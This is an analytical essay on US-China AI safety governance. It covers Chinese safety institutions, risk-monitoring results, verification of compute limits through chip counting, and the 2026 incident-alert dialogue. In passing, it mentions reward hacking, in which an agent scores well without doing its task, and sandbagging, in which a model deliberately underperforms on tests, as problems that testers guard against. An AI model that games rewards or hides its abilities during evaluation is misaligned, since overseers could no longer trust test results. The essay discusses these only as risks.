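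The government has also built new institutions. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in February 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. In 2026 TC260, an important standards body, set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, in March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to accept each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260 then published a 90-page report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and proposed eight standards for them. State-backed testers have also widened their tests to cover frontier risks.

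China's diplomacy has been broader and vaguer. At the 2025 World AI Conference, China proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation but gave few details, and the conference issued an action plan with specific safety proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event found it unclear how the plan would be implemented.

Companies have changed the least, or at least have published the least. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results available by the day of release. The companies may have run tests privately, and the sample includes years when few developers anywhere published safety results. But a foreign government deciding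 whether to trust a Chinese model would have had very little published evidence to use.

In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported recent safety efforts at several Chinese AI companies. ByteDance had a new safety department, and Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. DeepSeek was working against reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing its task, and Moonshot had moved to curb the use of its Kimi models for hacking. American companies take these measures too, and the Chinese companies adopted them without a treaty.

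Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as regulatory compliance. Some people they cite say American limits on computing power leave the laboratories less of it for safety tests. If so, chip controls reduce safety testing, which supporters of the controls in the AI safety field rarely take into account. But this explanation is also a convenient excuse, since a laboratory short of chips still chooses how to use the ones it has.

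### What the risk monitoring shows

Since 2025 Concordia has run a platform that tests models from leading developers in China and abroad. It gives each model a risk index for hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls if its safeguards are good, so a rising index can mean greater capability, weaker safeguards, or both.

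The first results covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that over the previous year the highest recorded index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The hacking index for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, so Chinese developers can evidently reduce some risks.

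In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform a month earlier, so changes in the tests may account for part of the increase.

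Lack of progress on loss of control is bad for coordination because the two countries' interests overlap most on this risk. A government might welcome a model that is good at hacking its rivals, but it gains nothing from one that its own developers cannot control. The finding applies to frontier models in general, so it does not show a failing of Chinese companies alone.

### Safety, security and enforcement

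Chinese officials have not treated loss of control as a top priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that AGI could escape human control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

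The ranking may already be out of date. In September 2026 China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and TC260 published the third version of its safety framework. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the framework warns AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", which is close to Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. Even so, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That view would make them less willing than the most worried Americans to accept burdensome limits.

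Chinese documents on AI safety are also hard to interpret because Chinese uses one term, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Ding translates it as "safety/security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* can be about runaway systems, stolen data or political speech. Graylin and colleagues found that regulators concentrate on controlling content. The vice-chairs of TC260's safety group include people from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from the national cybersecurity response centre. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that when the industry ministry began work on a safety benchmark in July 2026, it was aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements by models). Counting Chinese documents about "AI safety" therefore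 exaggerates how far the two countries agree. The agreement may still be real, because a government that wants to control what models say also has good reason to want controllable models.

Most of the documents on frontier risk are also not law. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the clause created no new legal requirements and that a standard for AI emergencies from around the same time barely mentioned frontier risks. Standards and frameworks show companies what officials care about and sometimes become binding later, but until then companies can ignore much of them.

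Chinese regulators can write strict rules when they want to. In 2026 they banned AI services that act as virtual partners or family members for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But they dropped draft requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale. Limits on frontier AI would burden those companies far more, and Beijing has not yet imposed such limits on any of them to keep AI under human control.

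## Whether safety rules can be agreed and verified across separate stacks

Binding limits on frontier AI would need verification, and chips are the easiest input to monitor. People can copy or hide data and algorithms, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors, which sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity.

### How one country could check another

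Governments would first count chips, because a limit on training does little if a country owns chips that nobody knows about. They would add up the chips in factory output and sales records and compare the total with what owners declare. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, while satellite images and electricity records would help find undeclared ones.

Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips were doing. A check built into the hardware could record how many chips were working together and for how long. It could also help them distinguish training a new model from running a finished one, which is called inference. The two countries could also test the models, for instance by running the same experiments to measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

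Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, although verifying rules on what happens inside data centres would take a few years of serious work to make possible. They expected some activities to remain very hard to verify, above all the detailed behaviour of mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. They also found that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

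The paper deliberately assumes conditions that make verification hard: developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms might improve quickly, armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. It judges that, under these conditions, countries could already verify a project that pools resources and, with some political limits, the sharing of knowledge about risks. They could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

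Under one scheme in the report, countries would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a shared data centre whose hardware and code both sides had inspected. The devices might keep a sealed record of calculations, for example, and the shared centre could repeat a random sample of them and report only whether it matched what the owner had declared. This would ease the main political problem, which is that the openness a country needs to prove compliance can also expose its secrets.

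A much stricter proposal came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4×10^24 operations to train, so the ban would prevent companies from training new models on the scale of some they have already released.

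The draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers as well as chip records. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information, and that governments were not yet willing to adopt it.

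### What a second chip supply does to the count

Both proposals depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues rely on the concentration of the chip industry to track new ones, but they warn that supply bottlenecks could loosen if governments wait. A complete Chinese supply chain would loosen them a great deal. American officials have no sales records for Huawei's chips, and estimates of the company's output already vary widely.

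Suppose a country has a million AI chips, hides as many of them as the counting error allows, and trains a model on the hidden chips. Assume each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Counting error | Hidden chips | Time for a run of 10^26 operations | Time for a run of 10^24 operations | Power needed |
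|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 145 days | 35 hours | 28 megawatts |
| 20% | 200,000 | 14 days | 3.5 hours | 280 megawatts |

With the smaller error, a run of 10^26 operations would take almost five months, which gives a whistleblower or a satellite analyst time to notice. With the larger error, the country could finish the run between two monthly inspections. That would make breakout more tempting, but the 200,000 chips would also be harder to hide. They would use as much electricity as more than 200,000 American homes, and that demand would stand out unless the country spread the chips over many sites.

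The level of the limit matters even more than the counting error. At MIRI's threshold of 10^24 operations, about 80 hidden chips could complete a forbidden run in a year. No census of a million chips would be accurate enough to detect 80 missing ones, even if one company made them all. A treaty this strict would have to depend on finding secret sites and on reports from people who worked there, so the use of separate chips by the US and China would be only one of its problems. A poor count would do more damage to a treaty with a higher limit, because a good count could support that treaty.

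### Hardware, tests and people

Decoupling could also make hardware checks harder to accept. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Washington would have just as much reason to doubt a Huawei chip that reported on its own activity.

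The Oxford scheme avoids part of this problem because both sides could inspect the verification devices, which would be much simpler than an AI processor. A split stack would still add work because different chips round numbers slightly differently. To repeat calculations reliably, the shared data centre would probably need both American and Chinese chips, with the right software for each, which seems expensive but feasible.

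Shared tests are more workable for now. US government testers have assessed Chinese open-weight models, but a test that works well on an American model may underestimate a Chinese one if the testers don't know its language or software tools well. A model might also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. And testing a published model reveals nothing about a stronger one the developer hasn't released. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, governments would have to negotiate over test results.

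The loss of contact between researchers is harder to measure, but it could matter a great deal for a treaty that relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Someone who knows a foreign laboratory's staff is more likely to notice when several of them stop publishing or disappear into a government project. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, similarly value safety talks because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, though this may lead Chinese officials to say less.

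### Verification without shared suppliers

The United States and the Soviet Union had separate nuclear industries and still managed to check each other's weapons. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not come into force for 16 years, partly because the Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while scientists disagreed about how to estimate the size of a Soviet explosion from distant seismic readings.

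In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Harack and colleagues cite a similar case, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which new verification methods helped make possible.

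Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a forbidden training run can look much like ordinary work in a data centre. So the Cold War record doesn't prove that AI limits could be verified, though it does weaken the claim that verification needs a common supply chain. It also suggests that, as a practical first step, American and Chinese engineers could test their instruments in one data centre in each country, long before their governments agreed on any limit.

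Separate stacks might help because China may accept checks on its own chips more readily than checks on American ones. It would not have to worry that a verification feature could also switch the chip off, and it could dispute an inspector's finding without fearing for its chip supply. But China would also find it easier to leave the agreement, since the United States could no longer respond by withholding chips.

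### Chip controls as leverage

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that export controls leave fewer chips to count and may give the United States leverage. Whether the controls make counting easier depends on how much they shrink China's stock and how much they worsen estimates of it. In the example above, a tenfold increase in the error hides ten times as many chips. If the controls also cut the total to a tenth, the number of hidden chips would stay the same.

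The leverage would come from a trade, sometimes called "chips for safety", in which Washington would loosen its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. This requires something that China wants and the United States is willing to give. Nvidia's H200 chip may not qualify, because Beijing has held back large-scale imports. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and thought China was probably many years behind with its own chip stack.

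Chipmaking equipment would be a better offer because Chinese factories still depend on foreign tools, but it would also help China build more of the chips that outsiders find hardest to count. A deal might have to include access to the factories that use the equipment, which neither government has publicly proposed.

Export controls and joint safety rules can coexist in principle. The MIRI treaty would use export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs against countries outside the agreement. Combining the two is harder when the treaty partners are still restricting each other, as the United States and China are now. But the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during the Cold War without ever having free access to American technology.

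### Better algorithms weaken every limit on computing

A limit on training operations assumes that more dangerous models take more operations to train. That holds for a given set of algorithms, but algorithms keep improving. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had caused most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned only larger training runs would have allowed these models.

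Better algorithms also help a country that cheats. If they cut the computing needed to train a given model to a tenth, the 20,000 hidden chips in the example could train it in 14 days instead of 145. This would have the same effect as increasing the counting error from 2% to 20%, and it would happen even if every chip came from one supplier.

Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but monitoring would then cover more and more ordinary computing. They could also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, though a few people with a modest number of chips are harder to find than a large training run. Chip limits might still slow the search for better algorithms, since that search also depends on computing power, which Kaplan considers "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even so, a government that spends years perfecting a chip count may have much less to gain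 from it by the end.

### What the government talks have produced

The US and China exchanged views at their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the talks with producing an agreement later that year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. That agreement resembles a binding limit, but it gave neither country a way to check whether the other complies.

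In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the lapsed dialogue, but not yet to exchange warnings. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrower work, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept compliance rules that the United States had written alone. An inspection scheme designed in Oxford or California would therefore need Chinese co-authors, however good the engineering.

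The September talks got further, with Bessent proposing to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had long wanted to reopen.

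Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's term for all AI, and said both sides had adopted the term. But the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

On paper, this reached the level of exchanging warnings. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, a Chinese source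 close to the negotiations attributed the missing details to a shortage of time and said they would wait for November. The commentary called for deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. These would make the voluntary channel mandatory, and each country would then need a way to learn of incidents the other had concealed.

On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a start on shared tests, but when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they announced no such exchange. Trump said they both favoured guardrails, at least at a minimal level. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet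 med Xi* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it mentions no such agreement. Any such agreement would concern the area where verification is weakest. Harack and colleagues rated rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and judged that they would be only somewhat more verifiable after five years of work.

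It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Abiri's (2026) opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described it on 24 November as due that month. Abiri considered the incident channel a good first step but pointed out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

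The talks complicate both sides of the decoupling argument. The two governments agreed on an incident channel while their stacks were moving apart, so a deepening split does not rule out an agreement to exchange warnings. But Washington kept the controls out of the negotiations, so they have not visibly led to any safety commitments. Neither government has yet proposed a limit that would require counting chips, so the claim that separate stacks would prevent binding limits remains untested.

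For now, a trade dispute may be a more immediate threat to the dialogue than the difficulty of verification. China's commerce ministry says the September session took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the AI talks could stop if the trade talks broke down. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to strain relations.
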